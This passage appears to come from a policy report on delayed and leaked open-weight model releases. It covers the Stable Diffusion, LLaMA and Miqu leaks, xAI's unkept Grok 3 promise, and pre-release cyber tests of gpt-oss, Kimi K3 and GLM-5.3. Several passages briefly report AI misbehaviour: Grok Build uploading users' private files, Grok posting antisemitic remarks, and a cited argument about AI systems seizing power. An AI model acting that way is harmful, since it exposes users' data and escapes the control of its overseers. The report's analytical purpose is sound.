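The GPT-2 detectors had become unreliable by 2025. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open-source RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output against text from GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose its thresholds to suit their own test texts, which should have helped it, but it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, and missed up to 51% of machine-written ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, had error rates close to zero on both human and machine-written text, so text from newer models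 could still be detected in 2025, but this required a newer detector.

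## Leaks that ended closed periods early: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Mistral

OpenAI kept control of GPT-2's weights throughout its nine-month wait, so people who wanted the largest model early had to train their own copy. A leak is worse for the developer because it lets people download the original. Between August 2022 and January 2024, the weights of four prominent models became public earlier than the company holding them back had wanted. In at least three cases, the weights came from someone who already had legitimate access.

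| Model | Who had the weights | Planned public release | How the closed period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, first version | Just over a thousand researchers | August 22, 2022 | A copy was on 4chan by about August 17, 2022 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stability AI and its partner Runway | No known date | Runway published the weights on October 20, 2022 |
| LLaMA | Researchers whom Meta had approved | None announced | Somebody posted a link on 4chan on March 3, 2023 |
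| "Miqu", an older Mistral model | A few early customers | None announced | A customer's employee leaked a copy around January 28, 2024 |

### Stable Diffusion: a leak and a disagreement

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. A researcher at Runway, a creative software company, and another at LMU Munich led the work, with support from the start-up Stability AI. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day when the company began what it called the first stage of release. Hugging Face would host the weights for approved researchers, and the public would get them "soon". On August 18, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received access the week before.

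By then the model had probably leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated August 17, concerns users of the anonymous message board 4chan who were reportedly using a leaked copy to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. It isn't clear who leaked the weights, but the most likely source is one of the many researchers who had received them.

Stability AI still released the model publicly on August 22 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the leak shortened the closed period by about five days. The leak also made a safeguard pointless, since Stability AI had meant to give the model only to people who signed up with an email address and a reason for wanting it, according to MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew.

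After the leak, Reddit banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on non-consensual intimate images. Common Sense Media (2024), which reviews technology for families, reported that people had used Stable Diffusion to make lifelike images of child sexual abuse and had sold them online. Most of this would have happened without the leak, which came only five days before the public release on August 22. After that, anyone with a good graphics card could run the model at home and switch off Stability AI's filter for sexual images, which worked poorly anyway.

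DALL-E 2 is the more useful comparison. It was a similar model that OpenAI had offered only through its own website since April. OpenAI filtered requests and images and banned users who kept trying to get around the filters. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive pictures. They still blamed OpenAI for part of what happened with Stable Diffusion, because OpenAI had published enough about its method to help others build a copy.

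Stable Diffusion 1.5 became public because two partners, Stability AI and Runway, disagreed. Stability AI was offering a version 1.5 on its own website, DreamStudio, while keeping the weights private. Runway published them on October 20, the date of an early edit to the model's Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022). In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, announced that Stability AI had asked the site to remove the model and had called it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that nobody had breached anything. He wrote that Runway and LMU Munich had developed the model and that it carried an open licence, and he thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request.

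Other people in the thread argued about whether Runway had behaved well. Some thought Stability AI had promised the weights weeks earlier and Runway was only keeping that promise. Several attributed the delay to political pressure over sexual images, particularly from the California congresswoman Anna Eshoo. If they were right, Runway cut short a delay that was at least partly about safety. One participant argued that anyone with a copy of version 1.5 could lawfully have published it, because it was further trained from earlier versions whose licence let people distribute modified copies. Stability AI backed down, so nobody had to settle that question.

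It is hard to attribute any harm to version 1.5 in particular, because people who wanted to make abusive images already had its predecessor. The episode mattered more for how companies share control of a release. In a later policy document, Stability AI described version 1.5 simply as a model that Runway had released, and said that Stability AI had taken over exclusive development from version 2.0 onwards. Unless a company develops a model alone, it needs its partners to agree on the release date beforehand, because one of them could otherwise end the closed period early.

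### LLaMA: one week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The licence ruled out commercial use. LLaMA is a good test of how long weights stay private once a developer starts sharing them with outsiders, although it was not strictly a delayed open-weight release, because Meta gave no date for a wider release.

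The LLaMA weights stayed private for a week. On March 3, somebody posted a link to a torrent of the model on 4chan. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer interviewed for The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched.

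Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts online as shawwn, worked out where the files had come from. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces he already had. One contained the download link Meta had sent to an approved applicant, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. Presser used the link to download LLaMA from Meta's servers and told others about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes putting his copy on a Cloudflare storage service, which, unlike most, doesn't charge for downloads. He assumed thousands of people got the model that way.

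Presser also thought that Meta could find the leaker, because it had probably generated a separate link for each applicant. Meta wouldn't answer The Verge's questions about the source of the leak. Identifying the leaker could only discourage others from leaking models in the future, since copies were already on other people's computers.

In a statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but said that its strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that the leak would not make Meta give up open research. Meta also tried to get copies removed. On March 20, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a firm acting for the company sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) against Presser's repository. GitHub applied the notice the next day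 to 403 repositories, made up of Presser's and other people's copies of it, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

Many people expected a wave of abuse. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the risk of fraud, malware, harassment and other harms. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) briefly lists what had happened in the three months since the leak. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there. Stanford had also taken down Alpaca, a chatbot it had built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca is poor evidence about the leak, since academics could get LLaMA from Meta by applying. The senators also gave an example of how a fraudster could use the model, though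 not a case of actual fraud. LLaMA would write a message asking for money from someone pretending to be the recipient's son, which ChatGPT refused to do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted the predictions in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, written about three days after the leak. They observed that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years. Disinformation was already very cheap to produce, they argued, so a better text generator would not remove the real obstacle. They knew of no documented malicious campaigns using language models, but they did not count student cheating or websites full of machine-written spam as malicious, though some readers might. As with GPT-2, the lack of known cases is also weak evidence, since Meta couldn't see what people did on their own computers.

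The benefits were easier to see, though getting them took some work. Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser traced the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and after he changed them he judged it close to GPT-3. Hardware was another obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own machines that could run the largest version. But on March 12, nine days after the leak, a programmer got a smaller version running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist's computer, with four gigabytes of memory, as Willison (2023) noted in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*.

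Willison expected LLaMA to remain mainly a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its licence. After the leak, Meta's restrictions mostly held back the people it had least reason to worry about, which is an underrated drawback of leaks. A hospital or a software company with lawyers will not build on stolen weights, but a scammer doesn't care about the licence. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, said that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still couldn't get it easily but every determined malicious actor could.

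Biderman worried that if researchers leak what a company lends them in good faith, companies will find it harder to lend anything in future. In the same week, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, feared the opposite reaction. He thought Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its competitors, and that this could start a "race to the bottom" in control over models. Meta's later conduct fits Clark's worry better than Biderman's, since the company released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights businesses could download too.

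### Mistral: a customer's copy

The next leak involved a model that the French company Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mistral made it for a few selected customers, and some of them received the weights. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". *Quantizing* a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

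VentureBeat reported a few days later that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked file was a quantised copy with a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model and perhaps tell which customer received that copy. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file.

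Mistral had reason to be relaxed about the leak. Mensch described the model as an old one and said the company had made good progress since. It was still very good for a free model. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early tests by users put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Somebody soon published an unquantised version. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, speculated that fine-tuned versions might beat GPT-4 "pretty soon".

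Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported any misuse, but both were writing within days of the leak and could hardly have known of any. The documented benefit is also modest, since hobbyists got a strong model for free but without a licence that would have let a company rely on it. The case is useful because it shows that a developer that vets organisations still relies on everyone inside them who can copy a file. Mistral had chosen its customer, and the customer had presumably signed a contract, but one of the customer's employees leaked the model.

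### Theft from the developer, and access without a copy

Outsiders can also steal weights from the developer itself, even if it has shared them with no one. None of the four models is known to have escaped this way. RAND, an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. It also identified 38 distinct methods of attack in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of RAND's work by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting an unpatched software flaw or obtaining an employee's login.

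*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered the best-known incident of 2026 on April 23. It describes outsiders gaining access to Anthropic's restricted model, reportedly by guessing where it was located online. The security company Centuri describes a handful of people from a private online forum who used the model regularly, starting on the day Anthropic announced it. Although the headline says "leaked", both accounts describe people using the model on somebody else's servers, and neither describes anyone taking the weights.

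That difference is the main reason to give defenders access through an API. Someone with an API key can lend, sell or lose it, and an attacker who gets it can do real damage, but the developer can watch for strange use, cancel the key and issue another. Meta cancelled its download link within two hours, but it could do nothing about the files people had already downloaded.

Each defender given the weights holds a complete copy on its own machines, protected by its own security and accessible to its staff. Every new recipient therefore adds another place from which the model can leak permanently. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, adds that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify as more people have access. Watermarks and individual download links help identify the source, but they can't recover leaked weights. Giving more defenders API access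 instead creates no additional copies of the weights, so it doesn't make this kind of leak more likely.

Keeping everything on the server has drawbacks, because some defenders can't send their data to an outside company and some research requires changing the model or looking inside it. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered an API or a "sandbox", a restricted environment in which researchers could have worked on LLaMA without downloading it. With hosted fine-tuning, such an environment could have served many of the researchers Meta wanted to help, though probably not those who needed to examine the weights directly. Hosting also doesn't stop a rival from lawfully publishing an equivalent model.

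### The chance that nobody leaks

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of copies. Suppose that a developer gives the weights to *N* recipients, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking them in any one month. One recipient keeps the secret for a month with probability 1 − *p*. If the recipients act independently, all of them keep it for a month with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a closed period of *m* months, the chance that the secret survives is

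(1 − *p*)^(*Nm*).

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p*, and the two examples differ only in the number of recipients.

| Recipients (*N*) | Monthly chance of a leak from each (*p*) | Months (*m*) | Chance that the weights stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 6 | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 0.25% |

A recipient with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model each month is very trustworthy. Twenty such people have an 88.7% chance of keeping it private for six months, but a thousand almost certainly won't. The chance depends on the number of recipients multiplied by the number of months. At this monthly rate, it falls to one half after about 693 recipient-months, which is nearly three years for twenty recipients and three weeks for a thousand. To give the thousand recipients the same 88.7% chance over six months, the developer would have to make each of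 them 50 times less likely to leak.

Stable Diffusion offers a rough check. Just over a thousand researchers received access, and the weights leaked about a week later. With *p* at 0.1% a month, the probability of a leak that early would have been roughly one in five. Stability AI may have been unlucky, but it is at least as plausible that its recipients were less careful than the example assumes. The temptation to leak is also probably greatest when a model is new and in demand, whereas the formula uses the same probability for every month. LLaMA can't be checked in the same way without knowing how many applicants Meta had approved by March 3, though the senators did ask for the total number.

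The Mistral case suggests that *N* should count everyone who can copy the weights, rather than only the companies that receive them. If 20 companies receive the weights and each lets 50 employees copy them, *N* is closer to 1,000 than 20, and the second row of the table applies. Companies can reduce that number by keeping the model on a single locked-down machine. The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, so it somewhat understates the chance that nobody leaks if the same event, such as a flaw in software that all the recipients use, tends to make several of them leak at once.

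With API access alone, *N* is zero and the formula gives 100% for any number of months. The remaining danger is that someone steals the weights from the developer. If the monthly probability of such a theft is *q*, the weights stay secret with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. A developer that hands out copies faces both risks and has to multiply the two probabilities. On the illustrative numbers, a developer that wants to give a thousand defenders a six-month head start would have to host the model for them.

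## Weights promised for later: xAI's Grok models and the cost of waiting

A developer may promise to publish a model's weights after a closed period and then never do so. The clearest example is xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI's delays follow its product cycle rather than a programme of safety testing. According to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), the company publishes previous generations of Grok once newer versions have stabilised.

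### Three promises about Grok

Musk has promised to release the weights of three Grok models. In the table, the promised and actual waits run from the day he made each promise, and the closed period runs from the day outsiders could first use the model.

| Model | First outside access | Date of promise | Promised wait | Actual wait | Closed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 3, 2023 | March 11, 2024 | Within a week | 6 days | 4½ months |
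| Grok-2 | August 20, 2024 | February 17, 2025 | "Coming months" | 6 months | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | August 23, 2025 | About 6 months | Over 15 months so far | Over 21 months so far |

xAI kept the first promise with a day to spare. It published Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies build on a model and sell the result. The model was still nearly current, since xAI announced Grok-1.5 only twelve days later.

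Grok-2 took longer and came with more conditions. Musk first promised the weights when he launched Grok 3, and Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that he promised them again in early August 2025. xAI published them on Hugging Face later that month. Musk called the model Grok 2.5, though xAI's page for it says Grok-2. By then xAI had launched Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the published model was two generations old. The licence restricted commercial use, and the engineer Tim Kellogg described it as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". Even when a developer keeps a promise to "open source" a model, the promise can leave the release date and licence terms unsettled.

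In his post announcing the Grok 2.5 release, Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months" (quoted in The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, 2025). That meant roughly the end of February 2026. On February 8, an X user asked him about opening Grok 3 and he answered "Yes", which TechBriefly reported as confirmation. There is no sign that xAI then released the weights. In late November 2026, its public weights still covered only Grok-1 and Grok-2, although it had launched Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 since July.

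xAI can publish quickly when it has a reason to. In July 2026, users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading entire folders to the company's servers. One user saw it take a password database and private photos, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounts. xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code within two days.

### Are developers publishing less?

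Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks the ten highest-scoring models as of September 1, 2026. Its key has three categories, "open weights", "closed", and "Weights promised, not shipped". The third label is sensible because a promised model is as useless as a closed one to someone who needs to run it on their own machines.

Meta's change of direction matters more than any single broken promise. Its Llama models made it the company people most associated with open weights. By August 2025 it had delayed Llama Behemoth, the largest of them, and had suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. It has released no new Llama since April 2025. On April 8, 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes as Meta's first closed model, with no weights and no paper on its design. In October, a Washington think tank,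 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), took up what such changes could mean for other countries in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

There is no general retreat from open weights yet, however. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since January 2025, yet Chinese developers have kept publishing. Webster thinks the government still has not decided how to balance openness against control. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights during the summer of 2026. But the supply depends on a few companies, any of which could stop releasing weights.

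### Why nobody can enforce the promise

When a developer promises weights for later, it gets some of the benefit immediately. In August 2025 Chinese companies led in open models, and the *South China Morning Post* headlined its report Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, on the strength of one old model and one promise. The costs come only on the due date, when the developer has to decide again. A simple way to write that decision is that the developer publishes if

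*B* + *P* > *C*.

*B* is what the developer gains from publishing the weights, such as publicity and programmers who get used to its models. *C* is what it loses, mainly because some customers would run the model themselves instead of buying access and because competitors would benefit. Promising to publish later doesn't change *B* or *C* and adds only *P*, the damage to the developer's reputation if it breaks its word. The Grok 3 case suggests that *P* can be small.

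As a model ages, *C* falls because paying customers move to its successors. Publishing an old generation is therefore fairly cheap, which helps explain why xAI has done it twice. But *B* falls too, because a model attracts little attention once other open models have overtaken it. Even a current open model may earn little. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but 4% of revenue. The developer's position can also change between the promise and the due date. SpaceX bought xAI less than a week before Musk's "Yes", in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk runs both companies, so the purchase may not have changed his plans, but xAI had lost $6.4 billion on its operations in 2025 and had good reason to put its staff on products that earn money.

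Outsiders have little leverage to hold xAI to its promise. Musk's post named no customer, licence or exact date, so it is hard to see who could sue over it. No one else can lawfully publish the weights either. Runway could release Stable Diffusion 1.5 over Stability AI's objections because it had a copy of the model and a claim to have developed it, but no partner of xAI is known to have either.

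A developer could make its promise more credible by depositing the weights with a third party, with instructions to publish them on a set date. But this would create another copy that could leak, and it would commit the developer to publishing a model that might turn out to be dangerous. That conflicts with Özcan and colleagues' proposed principle that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Some freedom to back out is therefore worth keeping, but a developer could say in advance, as Musk did not, which findings would make it withhold the weights, so that outsiders could tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

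### What people lose while they wait

Users of a hosted model have to accept whatever the developer does to it. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok, and within days the chatbot was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI then reversed some of the changes. A business with its own copy would have kept the earlier version, but it would also have missed any later repairs. Governments can interrupt access as well. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, completely offline.

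Privacy is another reason to want the weights, as the Grok Build episode showed. For most companies, privacy is a matter of contracts and trade secrets. It can be far more serious for dissidents, and *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, makes the privacy argument for open weights with activists under authoritarian governments in mind.

Researchers can still learn a lot from a hosted model. Within a week of Grok 4's launch, outsiders noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a question. But they can't examine the weights to find out why, or retrain the model to see whether the behavior goes away. They also can't count on repeating an experiment after the developer changes the version on its servers. Releasing the weights later would solve these problems for the old model but not for the one people are using by then. Some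 research on methods doesn't need a recent model, so the delay hinders it less.

Smaller countries' governments depend on published weights more than most users. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index tracks 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of those. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's co-authors, 19 of the 40 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. More than half therefore need someone else's weights, and CNAS (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign models they build on are American, with Llama the most common.

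A government with a Llama-based project can keep using its current model, but if Meta publishes no successor it must stay with an ageing base, move to another developer's weights or rent a hosted model. Many governments are trying to avoid renting, and CNAS attributes part of the interest in national AI to fear that Washington will restrict access. Chinese weights are the obvious alternative, and six countries in the index already use them. CFG, a Brussels think tank, objects in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that adopting them uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. A September 2026 article in Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries, which tied them to Chinese companies for years. The comparison is fair for hardware, maintenance and future models, but weaker for weights that a country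 has already downloaded, since the supplier can't switch those off.

For everyone, the weights lose value during the wait. Mozilla puts the *open-closed lag*, the time before an open-weight model matches a closed one's measured ability, at about 4.4 months. Its analysis measures ability by how long a task would take a skilled person. On that measure, leading closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the open models' figure doubles every 3.9 months. If a developer withholds a leading model for *m* months and the trend continues, the best open model at the end will handle tasks

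2^(*m*/3.9) ÷ 1.74

times as long as the withheld model can. That comes to about 1.7 times after six months and nearly five times after twelve. Trends like this can break, and task length doesn't capture everything people want from a model. But the result fits Grok 2.5. When its weights came out after a year, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*, the leading open models were already Chinese: Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

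Old weights are less useful to attackers for the same reason, so publishing Grok 3 now would probably add very little risk. Keeping it closed also does little harm to most users, because they can download something better. It does the most harm to people who want to study Grok specifically and people who made plans based on Musk's promise.

### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

A single late release is a nuisance, but the larger worry is that every leading developer will delay its weights, so that the best models are always closed and the public can only download older ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Meta were already converging on this policy by August 2025. OpenAI had approved its gpt-oss models partly because they were less capable than its closed ones.

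The essay objects that workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent their most important tools from a few companies, an arrangement it calls "digital feudalism". It argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on strong evidence of harm, and that experts disagreed widely about the catastrophic risks. Developers are also not the only ones who can prevent harm, since banks can block fraudulent payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The essay would therefore permit open models by default, with outside testing and a documented release decision if necessary.

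Data from 2026 give a mixed picture of how concentrated the market is. A manager at Reflection, which develops open models, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. But Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many different models, had open weights. Anyone unwilling to rent access to closed models has a reasonable alternative in open ones, which lag by about four months, as long as somebody keeps publishing weights. The manager concedes that companies may share expensive models "perhaps only for a time".

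The main reply concerns the burden of proof. Nobody can recall published weights, so confident evidence may come too late. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, accepts much of the case for openness, calling open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. He runs Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his condition is reasonable. It has also become harder to meet. The essay said in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but by April 2026 Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking.

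The two sides are closer than they sound. Outside testing takes time, so the essay's proposal implies at least a short wait before publication. The reply's argument is based entirely on danger, so it doesn't justify a delay like xAI's.

### When the laboratory doesn't wait

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative post from mid-2026, argues against delaying public access of any kind unless the developer also slows development and internal use. A laboratory that keeps a new model from the public usually goes on using it internally, including to build the next model, so the gap between what its staff have and what everyone else has grows. The main risk the post considers is that an AI system will seize power, either for its own goals or on behalf of a small group. By the time such a system reaches the public, an earlier model inside the laboratory will already have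 shaped its goals, so delaying its release does nothing at the stage that matters most. The delay also leaves outsiders less aware of what is coming and less able to respond.

The post also gives two arguments against its own view. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public access lets competitors use a model in their own AI research or train on its output, which speeds up the whole field. The post describes this second effect as plausibly the biggest drawback of early release.

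The argument is weaker for weights than it first appears, because most of the benefits it describes come from people being able to use a model, which a public API allows. Grok 3 was open to paying users from launch and to free users three days later, so withholding its weights did not hide its abilities from anyone. The argument is much stronger against giving a model only to selected defenders, which, according to the post, probably does not provide most of the benefits of a public release. Publishing the weights would still narrow part of the gap between outsiders and the laboratory's staff, because outsiders could also inspect and retrain the model, but it would help competitors more than an API does.

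## Holding weights for a few weeks: gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

While xAI took a year to publish Grok-2, three other developers have held weights back for only a few weeks. OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to do more testing. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days in July 2026 before publishing it. In August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week wait for GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than the company had expected.

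| Model | Length of the wait | Who could use the model meanwhile | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | About three weeks past the planned date | No public access | More safety tests |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 to July 27, 2026 | The public, through Moonshot | None on its countdown page |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 to about August 28, 2026 | Selected security partners | Security assessment and stronger safeguards |

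### gpt-oss: attacking the model before release

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. A few days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release without giving a new date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he wanted more time for safety tests and for a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained the delay by saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn. OpenAI published the weights on August 5.

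Nobody outside OpenAI could use gpt-oss on the company's servers during those weeks, so the model had no period of closed deployment. OpenAI instead tested what an attacker might do with the weights. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how staff fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

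The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold and had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but OpenAI judged that it would not advance the frontier of such models much. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is the right kind of test for an open release because it measures what somebody could turn the weights into, rather than how the model behaves with its refusals intact. OpenAI's staff also had more computing power and knew the model better than almost any attacker would. But the result depends on how well they carried out the test, and attackers have years to work on a published model and can use training methods and tools that did not exist in August 2025. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

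The test helped OpenAI decide whether to publish the model. It didn't make the model safer, because OpenAI made the dangerous copy only for measurement and released the ordinary one. It is unclear from Altman's announcement how much of this work took place in the extra weeks, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed the weights because of what it found.

### Kimi K3: eleven days with a fixed end

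Moonshot AI set the release date for Kimi K3's weights in advance. Its holding page on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3* (2026), counted down to July 27 and offered an email alert "the moment the weights are public". The page mentioned no safety test that the model had to pass before release.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the interval anyway. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the launch and four days before the weights came out. One of their benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. K3 never achieved the most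 serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also ran K3 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

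K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot had four days to respond, but there is no sign that it changed the model. It released the weights on schedule with a technical report (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

The eleven days let people learn before publication that K3 was well short of the most dangerous closed models. The estimate was rough, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a selection of their usual tests, and their overall figure for K3's hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

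Moonshot also had a commercial reason to publish promptly. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. For a company in this position, each further week of testing means turning away customers whom other companies could serve once the weights were public. On July 27 Willison (2026) counted seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Moonshot can earn something from these extra hosts because the licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with it.

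### GLM-5.3: two weeks for safety

Z.ai tied its wait to safety much more directly. On August 14 it said it would publish GLM-5.3 in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

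On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. It called the ability emergent, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai was presumably surprised by how well this training worked. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-writing tasks, it completed 130 within six hours, up from 39.

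According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was about level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws and well behind it at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

During the two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged on launch day that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were published. It then released them under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on use.

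It is hard to tell what the two weeks changed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as a safety evaluation with vetted partners. The Hugging Face page lists benchmark scores and test settings but no findings from that evaluation or resulting fixes. The main hacking scores on the page are the same as those Z.ai announced on August 14, so they can't show whether the published model differs from the one the partners tested.

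### What a developer learns from hosted use

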